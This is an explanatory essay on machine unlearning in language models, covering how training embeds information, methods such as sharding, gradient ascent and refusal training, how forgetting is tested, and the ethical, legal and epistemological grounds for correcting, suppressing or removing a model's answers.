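# Why a model should stop giving out particular information: falsehood, discrimination, privacy and copyright as reasons, and the remedy each calls for

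## How does a model come to give out a piece of information, and what can make it stop?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, and people then ask it questions to look things up. People may object to an answer because it is false or out of date, discriminates, exposes someone's private life, or copies a protected work. The reason for the objection is the *ground* of the complaint, and what a developer does in response, willingly or under a court order, is the *remedy*. A developer can replace a wrong answer with a right one (*correction*), keep the information in the model but stop it from influencing certain decisions (*disuse*), make the model what it would have been had it never learned from certain documents (*removal*), or only make the model less likely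 to produce some content (*suppression*). A developer can also settle a complaint by paying a licence fee or compensation.

Which of these a developer can actually carry out depends on how the information got into the model and what form it has there.

### From documents to parameters

A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input text into probabilities for the next piece of text. Its *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the input becomes an output. Current models have billions of them, which start out random and are set by training. During training, a program takes a small batch of text, runs the network to get a probability for each next piece, and computes a *loss*, which is high when the network gave a low probability to what actually came next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability,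 so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, changes each one slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with the next batch, without any step that stores a fact as a separate entry.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explained that this makes a document's influence hard to undo. Each update starts from the parameters that all earlier updates left behind. An early document therefore changes the effect of everything after it, and subtracting that document's own change to the parameters would not restore the earlier state. The program also draws its batches in random order, so two runs on identical data can end with different parameters. A fact usually comes from more than one document, too. The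 statement that Joe Biden is president of the United States, an example from *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024), appeared in news articles, books and casual messages in many wordings, and all of them moved the parameters.

Some learning programs, unlike language models, store their training examples as separate records. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, point to a very simple one, k-nearest neighbours, which keeps every training example and classifies a new case by finding the ones most similar to it. Deleting an example removes its influence, as with a row in a database.

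A model can reproduce some of its training texts nearly word for word, which researchers call *memorisation*. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the information in a model's training data from what the model can derive from it. If a training document contains the words "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", a model may memorise the number and reproduce it. If one document says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may produce the statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although neither document contains it. This is *latent information*, and it may be wrong, since Carlos might join the party by video. Many of the abilities that make models useful, such as imitating an artistic style or solving an equation, are latent in the same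 sense.

A developer can look for the source of memorised text, but latent information has no single source, so deleting one of the documents behind it may change nothing. Even after a phone number is deleted, a model that has learned from many other phone numbers may still put the same digits together.

### Where a developer can intervene

Before training, the documents are still in an ordinary dataset, where a program can find and delete particular items. A model trained afterwards learns nothing from the deleted items. But retraining is costly, and the search is difficult. Liu mentions the labour of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. Deciding what to search for is also hard. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer who wants an image model without Spider-Man could delete the copyrighted pictures but leave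 in photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody had complained about. Liu suggests that developers collect deletion requests and satisfy them together when they next train a base model, which many do periodically anyway, though the old model stays in use until then.

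A developer can also change the system around the model without changing the model's parameters. An input filter can block a question before it reaches the model, and an output filter can withhold a draft answer. A system prompt, which is text that the developer places in front of every user's question, can instruct the model to avoid a subject. All of these are quick to install, but something in the system must contain the information in order to block it, just as a filter for Spider-Man must be able to recognise Spider-Man. Telling a model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter works tolerably well, but to keep an obscure person's address out of its answers, the developer would have to write the address into the prompt, and it may leak from there.

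Many systems also use *retrieval*. When a question arrives, the system searches a store of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. If information reaches the model only this way, the developer can delete it from the store, much as from a database, but the system also makes copies. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to August 2026, describes how a system cuts a document into chunks, turns the chunks into numerical vectors, enters these in an index and may cache the answers. Someone's old address may survive in a summary or a cached reply after the original record is gone. One audit in the survey planted secret strings in the chat histories of assistants built on two models, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o-mini, and then deleted the raw records. The worst-case scores for extracting the strings word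 for word were still 0.20 and 0.22, because summaries had preserved them. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved these scores, and a full purge brought them to zero.

Deleting information from a model's external memory does not change its parameters. In another experiment that Xu and colleagues report, researchers deleted medical questions and answers from a model's external memory and also adjusted its parameters. Searches of the memory then returned none of the deleted items, but the model still answered 73% of those questions correctly.

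The remaining option is to change an existing model's parameters. Model editing changes them so that the model gives a different answer about a single fact. *Machine unlearning* is the wider family of methods that aim to remove or suppress information without training a new model from scratch.

### What counts as unlearning

Nobody can locate where a model stores a particular fact, so nobody can check directly that the fact has been removed. Researchers have instead settled on the standard that the unlearned model should be like the one the developer would have had without the data in question.

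Write $D$ for all the training data, $F$ for the *forget set*, the part whose influence has to go, and $R$ for the *retain set*, which is everything else. $A$ is the training procedure, so $A(D)$ is the original model and $A(R)$ is a model trained afresh without the forget set. The unlearning procedure $U$ starts from the original model, with the forget set and the data at hand, and returns a changed model, $U(A(D),F,D)$. Because training involves chance, $A(R)$ can turn out in many ways, and the comparison has to be between two probability distributions over possible models. If they are identical, the unlearning is *exact*. *Approximate* unlearning tries to come close. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give the usual version with tolerances, in which the following must hold for every set $S$ of possible models:

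$$\Pr[U(A(D),F,D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(R)\in S]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[A(R)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F,D)\in S]+\delta$$

Let $S$ be, for example, the set of all models that would recite Susan's phone number when asked. In the upper line, the chance that unlearning produces such a model is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance that retraining does, plus $\delta$. The lower line sets the same limit with the two procedures swapped. So $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the factor by which the two chances may differ, which is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and $\delta$ (delta) allows a small additional difference. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

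The tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit how well an examiner, given one model, can tell whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. If the examiner mistakes each kind for the other equally often, the definition guarantees an error rate of at least $(1-\delta)/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. With both tolerances at zero, this minimum is 50%, the same as guessing. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, it is 47.5%, still close to guessing. With $\varepsilon=3$, it drops below 5%, so the definition guarantees very little.

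Under this definition, an unlearned model may still answer questions about the deleted material. A retrained model may give a correct or half-correct answer by inferring it from other documents, and the unlearned model ought then to do the same. A model that refuses every question on the subject could be further from the retrained model's behaviour than one that answers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue on this basis that most work called unlearning in language models is something else, such as suppression, editing or training to refuse, and should be labelled accordingly. Usage has not changed so far, so a claim that a model has "unlearned" a text can mean any of these things.

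### Exact unlearning by sharding

Retraining on the retain set meets the definition perfectly, but it takes the full computation of training again. *Sharding* reduces that computation by limiting in advance how far the influence of any one item can spread. Bourtoule and colleagues divide the training data into parts, or shards, and train a separate model on each. All the models answer each question, and the majority answer is used.

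If a developer splits a million training examples into 20 shards and trains a separate model on each, every model learns from 50,000 examples. To delete one example, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains that shard's model on the remaining 49,999. The other 19 models don't need retraining because they were never trained on the example. Full retraining would have meant going through 999,999 examples, so the deletion takes about a twentieth of the computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation further by cutting each shard into slices, adding the slices to the training one after another and storing the model's parameters before each addition. Retraining can then start from the parameters stored just before the slice with the deleted example was added. With 50 slices, this further reduction ranges from none, if the example is in the first slice, to a factor of 25.5,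 if it is in the last.

The saving shrinks as deletion requests accumulate, because they affect more shards. Eight deletions spread at random over 20 shards affect between six and seven of them on average, and 39 deletions affect about 17. With 20 shards and 50 slices, retraining was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder photo-classification task, retraining for 39 requests was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each small model had too little training data. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points, but the deletion guarantee then doesn't cover that other data.

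*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the sharding guarantee holds on the further condition that deletion requests do not depend on the published model. People with a complaint will often fail to meet this condition, because they ask for deletion after reading a model's output about them. The paper's solution is to draw the shards independently of one another.

Sharding has mostly not been put into practice for large language models. A developer has to build it in before training starts, so existing models such as Llama 3 405B cannot adopt it. It also gives up training one network on all the data, which is the source of much of large models' ability. Research continues at a smaller scale, where *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops the method on convolutional networks, which are common in image classification.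 Brimhall and colleagues know of no exact unlearning method for neural networks that avoids retraining altogether.

### Approximate unlearning of a finished model

Most researchers who work on language models therefore start from the finished model and train it a little further, partly in reverse. In its simplest form the method looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big]\;+\;\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big]$$

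Here $\ell$ is the loss from ordinary training, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each part counts. Because the forget-set term has a minus sign, the program must raise the loss on the forget set to make the total smaller, which makes those texts improbable. It must also keep the loss low on the retain set, or in practice on a sample of it.

Raising the loss in this way is called gradient ascent. The loss has no upper limit, so the program can keep raising it long after the model has stopped producing the text, and the model's writing in general gets worse. Two methods from 2024 were designed to limit this damage. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes less hard on an example as its probability falls relative to its probability under the original model. RMU steers the network's intermediate values towards a fixed random pattern when the input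 is a forget text, and keeps them close to their original values when the input is a retain text.

These methods are still in use in 2025 and 2026, and newer ones build on them. Xu and colleagues describe versions that confine the change to a small set of added parameters, and others that attack the model during unlearning to make the information harder to recover later. Other recent work teaches the model to refuse instead of lowering probabilities. In *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for refusing questions about the target and answering closely related ones. Their method, ReRULE, extends an earlier one called RULE by storing the cases the model keeps getting wrong and training on them again. They tested it on Llama 3 8B, using a benchmark of 200 celebrities. The first two columns of scores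 measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

| Method | Questions about the target (lower means more forgotten) | Questions about neighbouring subjects (higher means better kept) | Quality of the replies about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 68.8 | 81.4 | 27.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 46.3 | 76.5 | 71.2 |
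| RULE | 27.7 | 73.7 | 89.1 |
| ReRULE | 24.2 | 74.1 | 82.1 |

All the methods left the model able to say less about neighbouring subjects. Gradient ascent did almost as much harm there as on the target, and it also spoiled the replies. The refusal methods have the lowest scores on the target by a wide margin, as one would expect from a model that has learned to decline such questions. As Yoon and colleagues point out, the benchmark measures how robust a suppression is, because it includes no retrained model for comparison. It cannot show whether the parameters still hold the information.

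### How researchers test the result

A test of unlearning must measure both forgetting and retained ability, because a model that outputs nonsense would pass a test of forgetting alone. To measure retained ability, researchers use general exams such as MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and questions close to the deleted material, where damage is most likely.

Forgetting is harder to measure. In a 2023 public competition with 1,121 teams, Triantafillou and colleagues used the approach closest to the definition. The teams received a model that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, and had to remove the influence of some of those people in about a fifth of the time that retraining would take. The organisers produced many unlearned models and many retrained ones, ran each on the same photograph from the forget set, and recorded the confidence each assigned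 to the right answer. They then looked for the rule that best separated the two groups of numbers. Better separation meant a larger estimated $\varepsilon$ for that photograph and a worse score. The organisers also lowered the score for any loss of accuracy compared with retraining. According to Liu, a retrained model would have scored about 0.19. The winner reached about 0.12 and plain gradient ascent 0.06.

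A related test is the *membership inference attack*, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an item was in a model's training data, usually from how confidently the model handles it. If the attacker does no better on the forget set than on material the model never saw, that is evidence of forgetting, though weaker than it looks. Brimhall and colleagues applied four published unlearning methods, one of them with a mathematical certificate, to a small image classifier. In every case they could distinguish the result from a model retrained without the data. Suppressing an item too strongly can also reveal that it was in the training data, because the model then gives it a much lower probability than a retrained model would. In one comparison in the survey by Xu and colleagues, a method that combines gradient ascent with a retain term suppressed its target strongly but did badly on privacy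 for this kind of reason, and it ranked higher when the privacy score was left out.

All this requires retrained models, and retraining even one large language model is usually too expensive. Some benchmarks avoid this by using small, artificial forget sets. TOFU, from 2024, uses profiles of invented authors, so researchers can train a second model without some of the profiles and compare how the two models rate true and false statements about the omitted authors. In many other tests, researchers ask the model questions about the target and count a failure to answer as success.

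Testing a model only on the information it was meant to forget can miss that information's remaining influence, most clearly when the information is latent. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who has trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now make it unlearn them. Afterwards the model fails every problem in the collection, so a test built from those problems indicates complete forgetting. But if the model still solves other hard problems that a model trained without the collection could not solve, the collection still influences it.

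## What makes a reason for stopping an answer epistemological, ethical or legal?

How much a model should forget depends on why people want it to stop giving an answer, and there are three kinds of reason. An *epistemological* reason concerns whether the model's users end up with true and current beliefs. An *ethical* reason concerns whether the answer wrongs someone. A *legal* reason exists when a rule gives someone a claim, such as the right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to make a company erase personal data in certain circumstances.

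The ground for stopping an answer is a fact about the answer, and one ground can give people different kinds of reason to want it stopped. If a model falsely states that a dentist lost her licence, the ground is that the statement is false. Her patients have an epistemological reason to want it stopped, because it misleads them. The dentist has an ethical reason and, where the law protects reputations, a legal one.

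Often only one kind of reason is present. If a model gives the wrong year for a medieval battle, users acquire a false belief, but it is hard to name anyone the answer wrongs, and normally nobody has a legal claim. A true answer can also wrong someone. *The Importance of Forgetting* (Basu, 2022) gives the example of someone who searches for a job candidate's latest publication and comes across intimate photographs that an ex-partner has put online. The photographs are genuine, so nobody is misled about what they show, but they violate the candidate's privacy.

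An answer may also break a rule without doing noticeable harm. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) describe how users of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, found that it could produce code nearly identical to existing public code. Some of its training code came with licences that set conditions on reuse. Copying a few lines without meeting those conditions may breach the licence even if the original programmer loses nothing.

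Aslam and colleagues also separate information from knowledge. Information is anything that may change what a user believes, whether or not it is accurate, while knowledge has to be true. Epistemological reasons for stopping an answer mostly apply to information that falls short of knowledge, but ethical and legal reasons can apply to knowledge as well. Aslam and colleagues count an objection as an ethical reason only if it could rest on an entitlement, such as a right to privacy, dignity or freedom from discrimination. A minister who merely dislikes an accurate account of a failed policy probably has no such claim.

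### Forgetting as part of a good memory

Forgetting something may not make a model worse, so not every removal is a loss to be weighed against somebody's complaint. Philosophers have questioned whether forgetting is always a loss for people, but their arguments need some care when applied to a machine, which may have no beliefs at all. Aslam and colleagues use a minimal definition, under which a system knows something if it has encoded it so that it can reproduce it or act on it under the right conditions. A system can know and forget things in this sense without believing anything.

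Michaelian (2010), in *The Epistemology of Forgetting*, argues that normal human forgetting comes close to a virtue, halfway between forgetting too much and remembering too much. People with amnesia forget too much, while a woman known to researchers as AJ remembered too much. She could recall what she had done on every Easter for most of her life, but her memory gave her no apparent advantage in her studies or daily life, and she spent much of her time going over the past.

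The argument is about the effort of retrieval, because human long-term memory practically never fills up. If someone forgot nothing, trying to recall her telephone number would bring up every number she had ever had, many of them out of date, and she would need to sort through them. Her memory cannot directly check which records have become false, but it can make rarely used records harder to reach. Since people mostly recall what fits their present circumstances, the rarely used records will include a large share of the outdated ones. Forgetting them makes her recall faster and more reliable.

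Michaelian argues that losing access to an old record is better than deleting it as soon as a new one contradicts it, because people often don't find out that a fact has changed, biological memory cannot overwrite records instantly, and an old record may become valid again. Michaelian therefore defines forgetting as a loss of information in which the record usually survives but cannot be reached. Frise, in *Forgetting*, rejects this definition. Someone may fail to recall a list of words today, even with hints that would bring it back tomorrow. She is forgetting the list, although the information is neither gone nor out of reach. This objection does not undermine Michaelian's case for the value of forgetting, but it does matter when testing a model, because one failed answer does not show that the model has lost the information.

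Michaelian restricts the argument to humans, and only part of it applies to a language model. A given model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each piece of text however many facts its training documents contained, so learning more facts does not slow it down. Its parameters also don't lose a statement because users seldom ask about it. The point about reliability does apply, because a model that encodes both an old and a new telephone number may give the old one. This is an epistemological reason to make the old number harder to reach, though not necessarily to remove it. The argument fits retrieval systems better, since they search through records and will return more outdated ones if nobody deletes them.

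### What a group loses when its members forget

Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019), in *Don't forget forgetting*, studied forgetting in groups by simulating a discussion of a yes-or-no question, like a jury's. The main version had 25 agents, 100 pieces of information and 100 arguments. Each argument combined one to three pieces and supported one of the two answers with a certain strength. Each agent could hold ten pieces and favoured the answer its arguments supported on balance. At every step, one agent shared a piece with the rest, and any agent whose memory was full had to drop a piece.

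Singer and colleagues compared three ways of forgetting. Agents dropped a piece of evidence at random, dropped the least informative piece (the one that made the least difference to their view), or dropped unused pieces first and then the weakest evidence against their view. The researchers also varied how agents chose what to share. The right answer was the one that all 100 pieces together supported. Across all the settings with limited memory, after 1,000 steps, the share of agents with the right answer was up to 15.4 percentage points higher when they dropped the least informative piece than when they dropped one at random. Changing how agents shared information made a difference of at most 8.1 points. After only ten steps, how agents shared mattered more than how they forgot. The researchers attribute this reversal to forgetting being permanent, since an agent can later share a piece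 it withheld but cannot recover one that everyone has forgotten.

Many philosophers would deny that such results make forgetting rational or irrational, because people cannot choose what they forget. Singer and colleagues answer that people cannot choose their beliefs at will either, and we still call beliefs rational. They are more cautious about the simulation, because it is highly idealised and a way of forgetting that is good for a group may not be good for each member.

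The result does not depend on human belief, since each simulated agent is little more than a list of pieces and a sum. Lack of control is not a problem for a developer, who can decide what to remove. The group of agents most closely resembles the public that uses a model. If many people rely on the same model and its developer removes a true statement, they all lose access to it through the model at once. The loss is smaller than in the simulation because people can still look elsewhere, which the agents could not. It is still an epistemological reason to keep true and informative statements, and it can conflict with an ethical reason to remove them.

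### False memories and useful guesses

Memory also adds things that never happened. Puddifoot and Bortolotti (2018), in *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, discuss experiments in which people study a list of words such as *baker*, *butter*, *dough* and *flour*, and later recall the word *bread*, which was not on it. In one experiment with six lists, participants recalled such words 40% of the time, as often as they recalled words that had appeared in the middle of a list. One explanation is that the mind links things that usually go together. The same habit helps people predict what they will find in an unfamiliar office.

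Puddifoot and Bortolotti call a mental process *epistemically innocent* if it has epistemic costs, such as false beliefs, but also brings significant epistemic benefits that no available alternative could bring without those costs. The costs of an innocent process may still outweigh its benefits. The condition about alternatives is the hardest to establish, and they acknowledge that it is speculative. Their evidence is that human memory reconstructs the past rather than storing complete records.

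Language models also make false statements, such as a wrong guess about Carlos's whereabouts, through the process that makes them useful. But a developer can often have the model look facts up through retrieval instead, or train it to say that it does not know. This makes a model's false statement about a real person harder to excuse as a side effect of a useful ability.

Aslam and colleagues use "epistemic innocence" more loosely, to mean the benefits of never having learned something. Their example is the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developer removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, after which it had more difficulty producing such images. Removing the images may well have been a good decision, but the argument about false memories does not support it, because that argument is a defence of processes that make mistakes and has little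 to do with ignorance.

### A duty to forget

In all these arguments, the value of forgetting depends on whether it helps people believe what is true. Basu argues that people can also owe it to one another to forget, because a belief about someone can wrong them even if the believer never voices it. Our identities depend partly on the stories others hold about us, and a person who has changed needs others to forget the stories that no longer fit. American juvenile courts used to destroy records for this reason. In 1965 the Supreme Court of Arizona described the policy as burying youthful errors "in the graveyard of the forgotten past".

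Basu's other main example is Mario Costeja González. Searches for his name led to old newspaper announcements that his home would be auctioned over social security debts, which he had since settled. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to remove the links, although the announcements could stay online. If they had existed only on paper, people would in practice have forgotten them, but a search engine showed them even to someone who was only looking for his email address.

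On this account, a person can forget something by losing every trace of it, letting it fade into the background, or walling it off so that it plays no part in their reasoning. Basu calls the last of these siloing, and it is close to disuse in a model.

Basu replies to the objection that nobody can forget at will by arguing that people have enough indirect control over forgetting to be responsible for it. In some experiments, participants told to forget a list of words managed to do so. Other objections lead Basu to describe the duty to forget as *prima facie*, meaning that weightier considerations can defeat it. The public may need to know what a whistleblower has revealed, even if the whistleblower violated someone's privacy to obtain it, and there may be a duty to remember past injustices.

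Developers have more control over what a model retains than people have over what they remember. Aslam and colleagues rely on the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. Demanding that a friend completely forget an embarrassing episode would be too much, but a developer can, in theory, retrain a model without certain documents. People may therefore be entitled to demand more of a developer than of a friend.

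The claim that a belief can itself wrong someone is harder to apply to a model. If a model has no beliefs, the wrong has to lie in what its users come to believe, in what people do with its answers, or in the developer's decision to keep the information. Basu concedes that we might have no duty to forget something we could remember without being affected by it, but would count keeping it from affecting us as a way of treating it as forgotten. Aslam and colleagues distinguish never knowing, forgetting imperfectly and merely keeping silent, and think that people may also object to the information being kept.

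### Four tests for a complaint

Knowing that a complaint is ethical or legal does not yet tell a developer what to do about it. For that, the developer has to find the ground. One way is to imagine a single change and ask whether the complaint would disappear:

1. Would it disappear if the statement were true and current? Then the ground is falsity.
2. Would it disappear if the answer no longer led to different treatment of a group? Then the ground is discrimination.
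3. Would it disappear if the person had agreed? Then the ground is the exposure of a private matter.
4. Would it disappear if the rightholder had granted a licence? Then the ground is the copying of a protected work.

Aslam and colleagues describe a hypothetical man named Dorian, whom anonymous users of online forums falsely accused of fraud. The posts later disappeared from the web, but they were already in a language model's training data. Because Dorian's name is unique, the model closely associates it with the accusations and repeats them even when a user asks about something else. Dorian wants the association removed, but the model should still be able to say that he is an innovative entrepreneur and a skilled gardener.

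This particular complaint would lose its basis if the accusations were true and current, so it passes the first test. It fails the others because the model is not treating Dorian as a member of a group, and users would still believe something false about him even with his agreement or a licence from the anonymous authors. The ground is falsity, which gives both Dorian and his potential business partners a reason to complain.

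Aslam and colleagues suggest that Dorian would expect complete removal. But a model that reliably answered that there is no evidence of fraud would resolve his complaint that the accusations are false, even if its parameters still encoded the posts. His best argument for removal is that the accusations might resurface, but that is a doubt about whether a correction will last, not a second ground.

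Aslam and colleagues discuss only the false accusations. The following variations on the case are new, and each changes the ground.

Suppose a model gives out an address that Dorian left three years ago. A friend who wants to send him a parcel would have no complaint if the address were current. Dorian does not want strangers at his door, so a current address would be worse for him, and his complaint would disappear only if he had agreed to the disclosure. The friend's ground for stopping the answer is falsehood and Dorian's is privacy, so a developer who corrects the address resolves the friend's complaint but makes Dorian's worse.

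**A spent conviction.** Suppose that Dorian did commit fraud as a young man and that the conviction is now spent, which in some countries means that most employers may no longer hold it against him. The model reports the conviction and its date correctly. Correcting the statement can't remove the objection, because it is already true, but Dorian's agreement would. The objection is therefore ethical and rests on the duty to forget that Basu describes, which may give way if, say, Dorian applies to manage a charity's money. The case also has an epistemological side. Basu points out that old evidence about a person predicts less about who they are now, so an accurate report of an old crime can give users a false idea of what Dorian is like today.

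**Worse loan advice.** Dorian asks the model how much he could borrow. It suggests a smaller sum than it does to people with the same income and debts, because his surname is common in an ethnic minority. The complaint would disappear if people with such surnames received the same advice as everyone else. Deleting every document about Dorian would probably achieve nothing, since the model learned the pattern from documents about other people. Removing names may not be enough either. *Supporting Trustworthy AI Through Machine Unlearning* (Hine, Novelli and colleagues, 2024) notes that proxies for race or gender can remain after a developer has removed either from a biased loan program. If the advice were worse only because of the fraud accusations, however, the reason for stopping it would again be falsehood, and correcting the accusations should also correct the advice.

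Suppose the model reproduces, word for word, an essay that Dorian wrote about growing roses. The essay is accurate, but that makes no difference to a copyright complaint, which a licence from the rightholder would settle. While Dorian owns the copyright, he can grant the licence himself. If he has sold the rights to a magazine, the magazine can object even if Dorian is delighted to see his essay quoted. If the essay also describes his illness, the magazine's licence would not settle a complaint from Dorian about his privacy.

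The tests show what a complaint is about, but not whether it is justified. The minister who dislikes an accurate account of a failed policy might say that the complaint would disappear if the model had asked for permission first, but that does not mean the minister was entitled to be asked.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) lists a further reason, dangerous knowledge, beside privacy and copyright among the usual motives for unlearning, and gives instructions for making explosives or pathogens as examples. The objection is to what users could do with the answer, so none of the four changes would help. Such instructions are more dangerous if they are true and current, they need not concern any particular person or group, and a licence from their author would not make them safer.

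| Ground | Kind of reason | Who may complain | What would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is false or out of date | Epistemological; also ethical and sometimes legal if it is about a person | Users whom it misleads, and the person it describes | A true and current answer |
| It leads to worse treatment of a group | Ethical, and legal where a rule forbids it | People who receive the worse treatment | Equal treatment, for instance because the model no longer uses the trait or its proxies |
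| It exposes a private matter | Ethical, and legal where a rule protects the information | The person whom it exposes | An end to the exposure, and for some people removal; their prior agreement would have prevented the complaint |
| It copies a protected work | Mainly legal | The rightholder, who may not be the author | A licence, compensation or an end to the copying |
| It helps users to do serious harm | Ethical, and legal where a rule forbids it | Anyone whom a user could harm | A model from which users cannot obtain the dangerous help |

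## How should a false or outdated answer be fixed?

People who complain that an answer is false or outdated usually want a correct one in its place. How a developer can supply it depends on the source of the error. The training documents may have been wrong, become outdated, or contradicted each other, or the model may have made the answer up.

### Where wrong answers come from

The fraud accusations against Dorian were false from the start. They came from particular posts, which a developer can delete from the training data before the next training run.

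Joe Biden was president of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025, so a 2023 news article that calls him president is not mistaken. A developer who deleted all such articles would make the model worse at saying who was president in 2023. It is better to attach dates, so the model can keep both that Biden was president in 2023 and that Donald Trump is president in 2026. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ready2Unlearn*, point out that news and other time-sensitive content needs updating or removal more often than established reference material, and they propose that developers prepare for this during training. Their method makes a model respond faster to gradient ascent, which helps suppress the old answer but does not supply the new one.

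When training documents conflict, it may be unclear which is wrong. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, discuss a claim that one dataset labels as true, that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. Its truth depends on whether the definition covers only people with about 20 dollars left after expenses or also those with 1,000. Documents that give different percentages may each be right by their own definition. A developer who kept one and deleted the rest would make the model sound more certain than the evidence allows. Unless one source is plainly more reliable, the model should report the disagreement.

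When a model invents a statement, no training record contains it. The wrong guess about Carlos's whereabouts, for example, came from combining two true documents. The forget set is therefore empty, and retraining on everything else just repeats the original training. A developer who does nothing already meets the formal definition of exact unlearning, but the model still gives the wrong answer. Deleting the two documents might stop it, but would also remove true information. The developer instead has to add either the missing fact or training that teaches the model to say when it doesn't know.

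Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, defines "knowledge unlearning" as the intentional process of dismissing outdated or incorrect information. This definition fits only one of the four origins, documents that were wrong from the start, and even there it is incomplete. One technique Oualha describes attaches randomly chosen wrong labels to the unwanted information and trains the model on them. That may be acceptable for a secret telephone number, but when the unwanted information is a false statement, it replaces one falsehood with another.

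Whether the old statement was always false or has become outdated also affects what else should change. Suppose a model has learned that at least one of a town's two pharmacies opens on Sundays. If the northern pharmacy never did, the southern one must. If the northern pharmacy has only now stopped opening on Sundays, nothing follows about the southern one, because the northern one may have been the only one that opened.

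### Giving up a belief and replacing it

Logicians have a theory of how to change a set of beliefs without ending up in contradiction. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard version, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that includes all its logical consequences (*Logic of Belief Revision*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Nobody reasons this perfectly, but the idealisation keeps the logic simple.

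*Contraction*, written $K\div p$, gives up the sentence $p$ and as much else as necessary for $p$ no longer to follow. *Expansion*, $K+p$, adds $p$ and its consequences and removes nothing. *Revision*, $K*p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision through the other two:

$$K*p=(K\div\neg p)+p$$

To come to believe a statement $p$, one first gives up the belief that $p$ is false and then adds $p$. Adding $p$ without giving up the old belief would put a contradiction in the set of beliefs, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

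Suppose a model falsely states that the dentist lost her licence. Let $p$ be "she holds a licence" and $q$ be "she may treat patients". Suppose also that the model's basic beliefs are $\neg p$ and the rule that she may treat patients if and only if she holds a licence. Together these imply $\neg q$. Contraction by $\neg p$ removes the false belief, and $\neg q$ goes too, since nothing else supported it. This leaves only the rule and no belief about whether she is licensed. Expansion then adds $p$, which together with the rule implies $q$.

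Deletion performs only the contraction, so it is at best half of the remedy for a complaint about falsity. A patient who asks the model after the deletion learns nothing about whether the dentist is licensed, and the dentist still has no statement that clears her. In AGM, the gap left by a contraction can remain, but a language model has to produce some next word, and it may fill the gap with a guess unless it has learned to respond with "I don't know."

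Outdated facts may not need to be deleted. The AGM theory of belief revision has no explicit representation of time, so "Biden is president" and "Trump is president" contradict each other, given that there is only one president. Once both sentences have dates, the contradiction disappears. AGM's Vacuity postulate then applies: if $K$ does not imply $\neg p$, then $K*p=K+p$, so the developer adds the new fact and deletes nothing. In practice, someone has to supply the dates, because most news articles say "the president" without giving the year in the same sentence.

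The dentist example also shows how a correction can miss a linked fact. Suppose the model had learned "she lost her licence" and "she may not treat patients" as separate beliefs, from different documents, and had never learned the rule that connects them. Correcting the first would leave the second unchanged, and the model would say that she has a licence but may not treat patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with two people who agree about how a politician will vote. One holds this as a basic belief, and the other inferred it from the position of the politician's party. When both learn that the party has a different position, only the second person changes their mind about the vote.

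### When silence is better than any available answer

Sometimes nobody has a true answer to replace the old one, as in another example from the Encyclopedia. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then a knowledgeable friend says the book is a historical novel. The reader no longer has a reason to believe that Cleopatra had a child, but has no reason to believe that she was childless either. The right response is contraction, which means dropping the belief without replacing it.

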